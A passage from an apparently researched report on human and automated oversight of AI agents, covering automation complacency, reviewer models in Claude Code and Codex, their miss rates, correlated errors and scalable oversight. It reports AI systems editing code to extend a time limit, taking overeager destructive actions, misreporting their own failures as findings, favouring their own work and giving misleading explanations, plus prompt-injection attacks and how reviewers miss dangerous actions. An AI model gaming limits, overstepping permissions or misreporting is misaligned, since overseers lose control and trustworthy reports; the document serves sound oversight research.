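The remedy for lost skill is to do the work regularly without AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. People work more slowly on the days they practice, which a company that bought agents to save time may resent. Practice is most valuable where the agent is most reliable, because overseers otherwise get the least practice there.

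An interface can help a returning user regain awareness before they have to decide anything. In the storage example, the manager might see a short account of what the agent is trying to do, what it has deleted since they last looked and what it has assumed about the remaining files. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking at important moments what assumption an approval rests on, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. That pattern could reveal fatigue before it leads to an accident, although a reviewer who is getting better at the job would produce it too.

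Most of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation, and a few are new. Hardly any have been tested on people who oversee AI agents for weeks or months. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that none of this is needed because people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only offers results for the user to assess, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to form good habits. The Claude Code figures suggest that people are adapting, but partly by letting more actions through unseen.

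### The moral crumple zone

When monitoring fails, the monitor is often the easiest person to blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

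In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not warn the driver in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

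The driver had been looking at her phone, however, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. They also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that such a job predictably produces. Both findings can be right, because a monitor can be careless in a role that would make most people careless. Punishing her does not make the role safer for the next person.

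The Patriot crew fared better, since the investigation cleared them of negligence and the British inquiry examined the equipment, rules and training. That approach also suits incidents involving AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell them to double-check the output without giving them a good way to do it. If an agent sends a false report while its user is at lunch, the user may have chosen to let it run, but the developer decided whether it would pause before submitting a form. Investigators who look only at why nobody was watching will miss the developer's decision, which could have prevented the harm.

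## Why does supervision get harder as a system takes on more kinds of task?

A general-purpose system would be harder to supervise than a narrow one even if it worked slowly. Someone who supervises a machine with a single job usually knows what normal work looks like, what tends to go wrong and what counts as a correct result. Mackworth's participants, for instance, knew exactly which movement of the pointer to look for. As a system takes on more kinds of task, its overseer knows less about each of these things.

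### Conditions and failures that nobody has listed

Makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions in which a car is designed to work, called its *operational design domain*, such as highways in clear weather. A safe record in those conditions is little evidence of safety on city streets. Drivers can also use the domain to know when to be ready to take over, for example when it starts to snow.

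In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that general models have no defined domain of use and too many uses for anyone to evaluate their risks as a whole. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving each aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposed assessing each intended use of a model separately.

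A company can rely on an agent's track record if the agent keeps doing the same job. But as Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, putting a system to a new use takes only a prompt. Suppose a company watches its agent clear log files for a month without a mistake, and then somebody asks the agent to tidy up the customer contracts. The good month is weak evidence of how the agent will handle contracts, and nothing on the screen shows that it is now working outside the conditions the company tested.

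The possible failures are just as hard to list. The operator of a bottling machine watches for jams, underfilled bottles and loose caps. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that because agents are designed to be flexible, nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way these might fail. The instructions behind the false police tip, for example, did not rule out submitting forms. Passi and Singh describe an earlier case, from 2024, in which Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

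When a system always does the same job, what people learn from each failure helps them supervise its later work. Narrow systems can still fail in ways nobody expected, as Knight Capital's router did when it restarted a function that the firm had stopped using nine years before. But a general-purpose agent does many kinds of work, so a lesson from one task may not apply to the next. For example, a rule about web forms will prevent another false police tip, but it won't help when the agent edits a contract.

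### Judging open-ended work

A face-matching system either names the right person or doesn't, but a written summary of a police investigation has no single correct version, and two good detectives would write it differently. Relins and Birks observe that such a summary can mislead even when every fact in it is right, because the writer left out some evidence or gave too much weight to the rest.

Bias also gets harder to find. With a narrow tool, researchers can compare error rates between ethnic groups. In a written summary, the bias may lie in calling one group's behavior "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Either word could be fair in a single case, so someone who reviews one summary at a time may never see the pattern.

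Even when a task has an automated test, the test can miss a standard that the work has to meet. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use.

An overseer also needs to know the subject, and a general-purpose system can work on more subjects than any one person knows. In one afternoon, an agent might draft a supplier contract, correct a tax calculation and change the code of the company's website, and few people could check all three. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. These may be the riskiest cases, because people know enough to feel confident and so see little reason to ask for help.

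A large organization can send each piece of work to a suitable specialist, though this causes some delay, while a small company often has only one person to ask. Relins and Birks add that reviewers need to know how general-purpose systems fail in a particular job as well as knowing the subject, and few people have that experience.

### The argument from policing

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, use these points to challenge the usual promise that a person will review whatever an AI system produces. They begin with narrow tools, where they think review can work. Suppose a tool estimates how likely a suspect is to reoffend, and researchers have measured how often its estimates are wrong. The officer uses information the tool lacks, such as the fact that the suspect has just moved away, to decide whether the score still makes sense, and doesn't check the calculation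 itself.

Now suppose the police ask a general-purpose system to read 40 witness statements and write an assessment. The system is doing analysis that an officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in it, the officer must either know the right analysis already or work it out. Either way, the system hasn't saved the officer the work of analysis. Relins and Birks conclude that the police can have either the time savings or meaningful oversight, and that promising both is "incoherent". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, makes the milder claim that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for using an agent.

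The comparison makes narrow tools seem easier to supervise than they are, as Green and Chen's experiment with risk scores suggests. But a police force that knows a narrow tool's error rate can at least decide whether to use it, even if individual officers handle the scores badly. Open-ended assessments may not have an error rate on which to base that decision.

Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can tell in advance which police tasks are high-stakes. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. If they are right, a police force can't reliably save time by checking carefully only when the stakes are high.

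### When is checking cheaper than doing?

The argument from policing assumes that checking a piece of work takes about as long as doing it. Suppose a task takes a person 120 minutes, checking the system's version takes *c* minutes, and a share *p* of the versions fail the check, so that the person has to do the task by hand. On average, the person then spends

*c* + 120*p* minutes per task.

If a check takes 20 minutes and a quarter of the versions fail, the average is 50 minutes, a large saving. If a check takes 90 minutes, the average is 120 minutes and the person saves nothing. Relins and Birks describe the case in which a check takes 120 minutes (*c* = 120), so the system saves no time even if every version passes.

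Computer-checked proofs are at the other extreme. Finding a proof may take a mathematician years, but a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify mechanically that each step follows from earlier ones. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and even if nobody could have found it unaided. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem matches what the mathematician meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

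The witness statements are an intermediate case. If the assessment cites 12 passages and each takes a minute to look up, the officer can check in 12 minutes that it reports them accurately. To check whether it left out something important, the officer has to read all 40 statements, which takes almost seven hours at ten minutes each. The argument from policing is therefore much stronger for omissions than for false claims.

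It also overlooks that people can recognize a good answer they would not have found themselves. Relins and Birks acknowledge that general-purpose AI could find hidden patterns in large volumes of police records. If a system points out that reports of two burglaries in different towns mention the same van, an officer can confirm this in minutes. Confirming that no third report mentions the van would take much longer.

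Even a quick check is useless if nobody does it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report for an advisory group that was reconsidering its advice to bar visiting fans from a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. In a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary says that the chief constable denied that the force had used AI for the report (Cooke, 2026). Another interviewee from the force told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. The chief constable later accepted this, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Anyone could have found the mistake in a minute by checking a list of West Ham's matches.

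The same report exaggerated the violence of Maccabi fans at an earlier match in Amsterdam. Cooke attributes the slant to confirmation bias among the police, not to AI. Inspectors established that the account was slanted by interviewing Dutch commanders and comparing the report with official Dutch documents. An AI system could slant an account in the same way, and checking it would take a reviewer just as much work. Using AI to help people judge such accounts might reduce that work.

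### The right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows why checking only the result can be risky. They observed a computational biology laboratory testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did ordinary research tasks. They focused on the goal-plan-execution gap, the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's standard method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures were close enough to the right ones to pass the test. The scientists had to review its steps to find that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

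The next result could easily have been wrong. Suppose the flies move at an average of 12 millimeters a second and the chosen fly also happens to move at 12. In another batch with the same average, the chosen fly might move at 20. Someone who checked only the first result would have become more confident in a method that failed on the second.

A conventional program for averaging the speeds runs the same steps every time, so a scientist who has checked its code can use it on the next batch. An agent may choose a new procedure for each run, even when the request is the same. One remedy is for the scientists to have the agent write a program that they check once and then reuse, which gives them a narrow tool again for that task.

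The laboratory's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described an error that is harder to notice. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs normally and the graph looks plausible. To catch the mistake, a reviewer may need to know both how flies walk and how the two languages number items.

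Ryo used a simple check to catch some other errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the analysis has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it can miss a one-frame shift and is no use for other kinds of task. Each kind of work needs new checks, devised by someone who knows that work well.

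Reading the full record is a more general approach, but it is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log of their 90 messages ran to 7,230 words and would take about half an hour to read, perhaps longer than working out the answer from a list of birthplaces. Yet Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues point out that agents can reach the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review the work as well as the result.

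A scientist could instead specify the method in advance. The laboratory team debated how much detail to give, and in one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt than with a detailed one. But writing a detailed prompt means working out much of the method first, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The trade-off that Relins and Birks describe for checking can therefore appear before the agent starts. Because this fieldwork covered only one laboratory, it can show how such problems arise but not how common they are.

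### From supervision to teaming

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that supervisory control, the approach behind Sheridan's levels of automation, fits foundation models badly. These are the large, broadly trained models on which general-purpose systems run. The speed and scale of their processing is only one of five reasons:

- People cannot follow, interpret and correct the processing in time.
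- The systems are poor at recognizing and reporting what they cannot do, so people don't learn when to step in.
- Their behavior varies and has almost no bounds, so people don't know what to expect or what an anomaly would look like.
- The range of tasks makes it hard to design a screen that shows enough without overwhelming the person.
- People who contribute less to the outcome feel less in control and less responsible for it.

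The article lists a lack of reasoning and planning among the models' limitations, but this is out of date. Agents now plan and complete many tasks that would take a person hours. The article's point about unpredictable behavior has held up better, because a more capable system can do more things that its overseer has to anticipate.

Tsamados and colleagues call intervening when something goes wrong *negative control*. They want to add *positive control*, in which people help to shape the system's behavior throughout the work. Their preferred form is *human-machine teaming*. A person and an autonomous system share a task and divide it again as circumstances change, instead of keeping to fixed roles. In the storage example, their four requirements might look like this:

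- **Shared understanding:** The manager and the agent both have a record of which data the company must keep and which decisions the agent cannot make well.
- **Communication:** The agent reports when it is uncertain, and the manager lets it know when they are too busy to review anything.
- **Commitment:** The agent fixes its course in advance, for example to delete only log files today, so that any departure stands out.
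- **Conventions:** After several jobs together, they have settled habits, such as always discussing financial records first.

Teaming is demanding because the person has to train with the system, keep up with the work and take part in it regularly. That should reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, but it also takes back some of the time people use agents to save.

There is little evidence about how well teaming would work in practice. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of which were short and used simulations or games in a laboratory. Realistic trials are expensive, partly because the systems keep producing new behavior. Researchers also lack clear measures of whether a team's behavior is legally and socially acceptable. An organization first has to decide how much risk it will accept, and that decision may rule out AI for some tasks, even with human control.

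Conventions also develop through repeated work with a system that stays much the same. But AI companies regularly update their models, and Relins and Birks warn that an assessment of one version may not hold for the next. A manager might spend months learning when an agent tends to ask for help, then have to start again after an update. Habits formed while clearing storage may not carry over to drafting contracts either.

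Teaming does not solve the speed problem. Tsamados and colleagues say only that familiar, predictable behavior can shorten communication and make interventions more timely. In the earlier fan-out example, cutting the interaction time from 4 minutes to 2 would let one person run eleven agents instead of six, but a person who tried to review every action would still have only half a second for each.

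A person who works as the agent's teammate also faces the usual trade-off between reviewing too much and seeing too little. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people who look only at overall patterns may notice harm too late.

### Does it help that the system can explain itself?

Generality also gives overseers an advantage. Knight's technicians could not ask their router why it was buying shares, but a user can ask an agent in ordinary language to explain its plan, answer questions and change course. In the customer list example, a user can tell the agent in one sentence to compare addresses as well as names, while changing a conventional program would usually take a programmer. A broadly trained system might also raise a problem outside its immediate task, for instance by asking whether the accountant needs the order database.

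*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends designing agents to justify their actions and defer to people when uncertain. In fields such as medicine, it favors agents that ask for clarification over ones that make confident mistakes. This could ease several of the difficulties of supervising general-purpose systems, provided the agent can tell when it is uncertain and explains its actions accurately.

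Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer then guesses what the same model will say about a similar patient, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. If the explanation reflects how the model really decides, the second guess should be better. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

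gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models' explanations of their own decisions contain some information that an outsider's explanations lack.

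The result is evidence that explanations help, but even with the best ones, observers got nearly two-thirds of the difficult cases wrong. Some explanations also misled observers. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five of their observers to the wrong prediction, which happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest models and about 7 percent for the leading ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

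The observers in this experiment were AI models, and people might use explanations differently. The questions also had only two possible answers, whereas a long agent run gives a system much more to explain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision the model is supposed to explain. Training can improve models' accounts of themselves, but *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) still treats the improved accounts as advisory and cautions that an unreliable account can be worse than none.

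An overseer can still get a lot from a conversation with an agent by asking for things they can check elsewhere. Zhu and Cai count an agent's success as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own report can confirm it. Corrections in ordinary language often meet that standard more easily than explanations do. If the manager tells the agent to leave all financial records alone, the manager can check in the cloud account whether it did. If the manager asks why the agent chose the order database, the manager can confirm from the cloud account that nobody had opened it for 90 days, but not that this was the agent's reason.

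## Can another AI system do the approving?

An AI model can review actions as fast as an agent proposes them, and in Anthropic's tests it stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But it also makes mistakes, and somebody still has to decide what it should block and find out what it misses.

An *automated reviewer* is an AI model that allows or blocks another system's actions in place of a human approver. Each action it reviews still waits for approval, as with a human in the loop, but usually no person is involved. The user is closer to a human in command. The companies that make these reviewers already rely on them. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026, OpenAI's equivalent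 covered most internal use of the desktop version of its programming agent, Codex.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which Anthropic set out in March 2026. It immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, since programmers normally keep a version history there and can undo a bad edit. Commands that match one of the user's narrow standing rules also pass. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

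Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The reviewer model first makes a fast yes-or-no check and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass this check run. If the model flags an action, it examines the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

Claude normally keeps working after a block. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

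The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the text of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude cannot argue for a bad action, and withholds the text because it might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the reviewer worse at catching dangerous actions. The reviewer missed the fewest when the user's messages were also removed, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. With so little information, the reviewer has no way to check many facts. If Claude cancels a computing job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

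In the storage example, this design would probably have saved the order database, at least at first. Anthropic's configuration guide says that a general request does not authorize a specific destructive action, so "clear the unused storage" would not cover deleting a database. The reviewer would block the call even without knowing about the accountant, and Claude might then ask the office manager about the database. But if the manager answered "delete the order database", the reviewer would normally treat that as permission, and the accountant would still lose the records.

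### Fewer interruptions, more misses

The share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through is its *false-negative rate*. In March, Anthropic published this rate alongside the share of ordinary actions that the reviewer wrongly blocked:

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary actions wrongly blocked** (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Overeager actions missed** (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
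| **Attempts to send data out missed** (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The second check examines only what the first one flagged, so it can release actions but cannot block new ones. Adding it was therefore bound to reduce wrongful blocks, but could not reduce misses and might increase them. It distinguished harmless actions from overeager ones fairly well, releasing about 95 percent of the harmless actions the first check had flagged and about 11 percent of the overeager ones.

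Auto mode returns to manual approval after 20 blocks, so wrongful blocks can bring back the stream of prompts it was meant to replace. The earlier agent performs an action every five seconds, or 720 an hour. If all of its actions were harmless, the first check alone would still block about 61 an hour, and the agent would reach the limit in 20 minutes. The two checks together would block about three an hour, and the agent could run for almost seven hours before reaching the limit.

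The 17 percent figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The test also includes only actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused them or because a later check flagged them. Overeager actions that went unnoticed are missing from the test, and they may also be the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For instance, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

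Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission requests, but arguably a step backward for people who reviewed every action carefully. By August it was making auto mode the default. This makes sense if few users review carefully, as the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests, but those who do may still be worse off with auto mode.

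### What the later results show

In that experiment, auto mode missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Those commands were obviously dangerous, whereas the danger of an overeager action often depends on what the user meant, so the result does not show that auto mode had improved since March. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed a much larger share of the actions that went too far.

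In the comparison of real sessions described earlier, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval. The severity scale ran from 0 (easily reversed, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it does not depend on the threshold for "serious".

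But these are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, which are not a random sample. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 100 in each do serious harm, and the system flags all of those. If it flags 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the system often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked an alarming action before it did any damage.

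The bias could also be in the opposite direction and hide some of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic's article does not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode or their share of all sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate the underlying rates of harm. A stronger test would randomly assign users to a mode and grade a random sample of their sessions. Since serious harm is rare, that sample would have to be very large.

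In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Any action outside that area used to require the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve it.

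Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

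An approval rate is a poor measure of vigilance, whether it is a model's 99 percent or a person's 97 percent. To measure what Auto-review catches, OpenAI had to construct dangerous cases, because its staff's work contained too few. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the artificial overeager actions, so it missed about one in ten. That miss rate is lower than the 17 percent for Claude Code, but the two aren't directly comparable because the companies used different cases and OpenAI's were artificial.

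The two designs also give the reviewer different information. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the relevant results of the agent's earlier actions. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. These checks let it verify facts that Claude Code's reviewer must take on trust, but seeing the agent's messages exposes it to the agent's own account of events. No published test compares the two choices on the same cases.

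Repeated denials interrupt the agent here too, after three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a denied action for one more attempt. The reviewer reconsiders the action in light of that approval, but can still refuse it if the organization's policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial. The user therefore cannot always overrule the model, although whoever wrote the policy has final authority over it.

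Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that provides some outside evidence on Auto-review. The testers tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read. Anthropic reports that 19 percent of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no reviewer, and 5.8 percent with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but hardly any succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps.

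Both reviewers leave many actions unexamined. If the customer list in the earlier example were in the agent's project folder, neither product would require approval for an ordinary edit that merged two customers with the same name. Exempting such edits suits program code, which usually has a version history, but a sales manager's spreadsheet may not have one.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They report that testers found cases in which Auto-review wrongly approved commands.

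### Models that check finished work

Developers also use AI models to check an agent's finished work before anyone relies on it. At OpenAI, a model reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Letting the model search the whole program and run parts of it increased both the share of faults it found and the share of its warnings that were right. OpenAI chose to let the model miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Anthropic made much the same choice when it added auto mode's second check.

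Claude Code has another checker, a model that decides whether an agent has finished its job. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this model does not run commands or open files, and judges only what appears in the conversation. "All tests pass" is therefore a good goal, because the agent has to run the tests and their results appear in the conversation. "Finish the project" is a bad goal, because the agent can meet it just by saying that the project is finished.

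Reviewing after the event also lets a company search far more material than people could read, as Anthropic did when it used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts.

### Do two reviewers miss less than one?

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, together they miss 1 percent only if their errors are independent.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous actions and two reviewers each miss 10 percent of them. Either reviewer can block an action, so an action gets through only if both miss it. If the 100 actions the first reviewer misses are no harder than average for the second, the second misses ten of them, and 1 percent of the dangerous actions get through. But if the first reviewer missed them because they look harmless, the second may well miss 60 of them and only 40 of the other 900. In that case, 6 percent get through. If both reviewers miss exactly the same actions,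 the second adds nothing and 10 percent get through.

In general, if two reviewers have the same miss rate *m* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If each reviewer misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses nearly doubles the share that gets past both, from 1 to 1.9 percent. Testing the reviewers separately cannot reveal this increase, so somebody has to run both on the same dangerous actions and count how many get past both.

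Even a person and a model can make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the testers and auto mode, compared with about 100 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Two copies of the same model are likely to overlap much more. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when auto mode launched, the agent could run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, and the reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6. Some users therefore had the same model proposing and judging actions. Qwen Code, a programming agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a similar two-stage reviewer. According to its documentation, *Auto Mode*, the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent unless the user has set up a separate fast model.

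An agent and its reviewer can share a misunderstanding as well as a lack of information. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra reviewing the work might well accept that conclusion.

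Models may also favor their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six recent models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and preferred their own output to better work by people. More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

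These findings apply more directly to checking finished work than to approving actions. A model that overrates its own reports may still stop its own agent from deleting a database, particularly if it receives only the command and none of the agent's prose. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's March test came from Claude itself, so the 17 percent miss rate already includes some of the effect of shared blind spots. Both companies also used artificial cases, which may not include this effect and could make a reviewer look better than it is in practice.

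Using a reviewer from a different developer should reduce the overlap in errors, though models trained on much the same text may still share some. It also means sending a record of the work to a second company.

Giving the reviewer better evidence may help more. Existing reviewers mostly judge the text of a command, which may not show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects, such as which files changed. If the reviewer approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

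On 682 programming tasks, agents under this system caused harm in 6.7 percent of cases, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent under six existing systems, including auto mode. Wu and colleagues used the same reviewing model for auto mode and their own system, so the difference between those two does not come from a better model. The system blocked only 1 percent of the harmless tasks in a second set, which they built themselves.

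The method works only where a computer can undo the trial run. Wu and colleagues had to disconnect the sandbox from the network, because nobody can take back a sent message. Their system could not have tested the deletion of the order database, which was in a cloud account.

### Who checks the reviewer?

A second model could check the reviewer and a third could check the second, but a person eventually has to check whether the arrangement works, which they can do without repeating every decision. An automated reviewer is easier to test than a human approver because a company can run it on thousands of stored cases overnight and repeat the test whenever the model changes. A person who took the same test every month would tire of it and start to remember the answers.

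The test cases need replacing from time to time because developers may adjust a reviewer until it passes a familiar test. In Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Apollo kept one set of attacks secret. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had caught.

Audits of real work are harder. In OpenAI's illustration, an auditor who spent 30 seconds on each decision could read the seven denials in under four minutes, but would learn from them only where the reviewer was too cautious. Any dangerous actions the reviewer missed are among the 713 approvals, which would take almost six hours to check. Dangerous actions are so rare that a small sample would probably contain none, so auditors also need a set of known dangerous actions. To estimate a miss rate of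 around 17 percent to within three percentage points, they would need about 600 of these, more than ten times as many as Anthropic had in March.

People also have to write the rules. By default, auto mode trusts only the current project and the places where its code is stored, so a company has to list its other systems in ordinary language, as it would for a new engineer. The company can set some bans that nothing overrides and others that a user can override by asking for the exact action. Anthropic warns that a custom list replaces the built-in rules unless it explicitly includes them. An administrator who adds one absolute ban without including them could remove the built-in ban on sending confidential data outside.

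Claude can scan the project and the commands from recent sessions, then draft the description of the company's systems and sometimes rules as well. The user accepts or rejects the whole draft and can edit it afterward. This saves work but adds another approval request, and a careless answer to it affects every later decision instead of a single command. The request therefore deserves the kind of attention people give to plans.

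Better sandbox boundaries can reduce the reviewer's work as well as the user's. If many harmless actions need review, OpenAI recommends changing what the sandbox allows, for example by adding a folder the agent may edit, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

A person still has to decide the cases that the reviewer sends back. At the rates in OpenAI's illustration, ten agents taking 7,200 actions an hour would produce about 518 approval requests under manual approval, but about two with Auto-review. One person can think properly about two decisions an hour. However, that person may not have looked at the agents' work for hours, and has to judge an action for which the agent found no safer alternative. In the case of the order database, the person would have to leave the screen and ask who in the office still uses it.

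## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

AI can help people judge some work that is too long or difficult for them to judge alone, but in experiments the benefit has varied a lot with the task, the judge and the kind of help. Researchers call methods for providing this help *scalable oversight*. The methods aim to produce sound human judgments, which developers use mainly to train and evaluate AI systems.

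*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and co-authors, illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. Its developers want an office that would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend hours on every training run, so the developers reward the robot for something quicker to measure, such as having no visible dirt on the floor. The robot may then learn to hide the mess under a rug. One suggestion in the paper was to inspect a small share of the runs thoroughly and learn from them when to trust the quick measures. The same problem arises when people train a language model by rewarding answers that look right, because a wrong answer can look right to a hurried reader.

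These methods do not by themselves solve the problem of speed. A person who needs five minutes to judge a dispute about one action can judge 12 an hour, while the agent in the earlier examples takes 720 actions in that time. The methods instead move most of the human work to training. A system that has learned from thousands of careful judgments can then act without waiting for human review. But if those judgments are consistently wrong in some way, the error can affect everything the system does afterwards.

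### Breaking a question into parts

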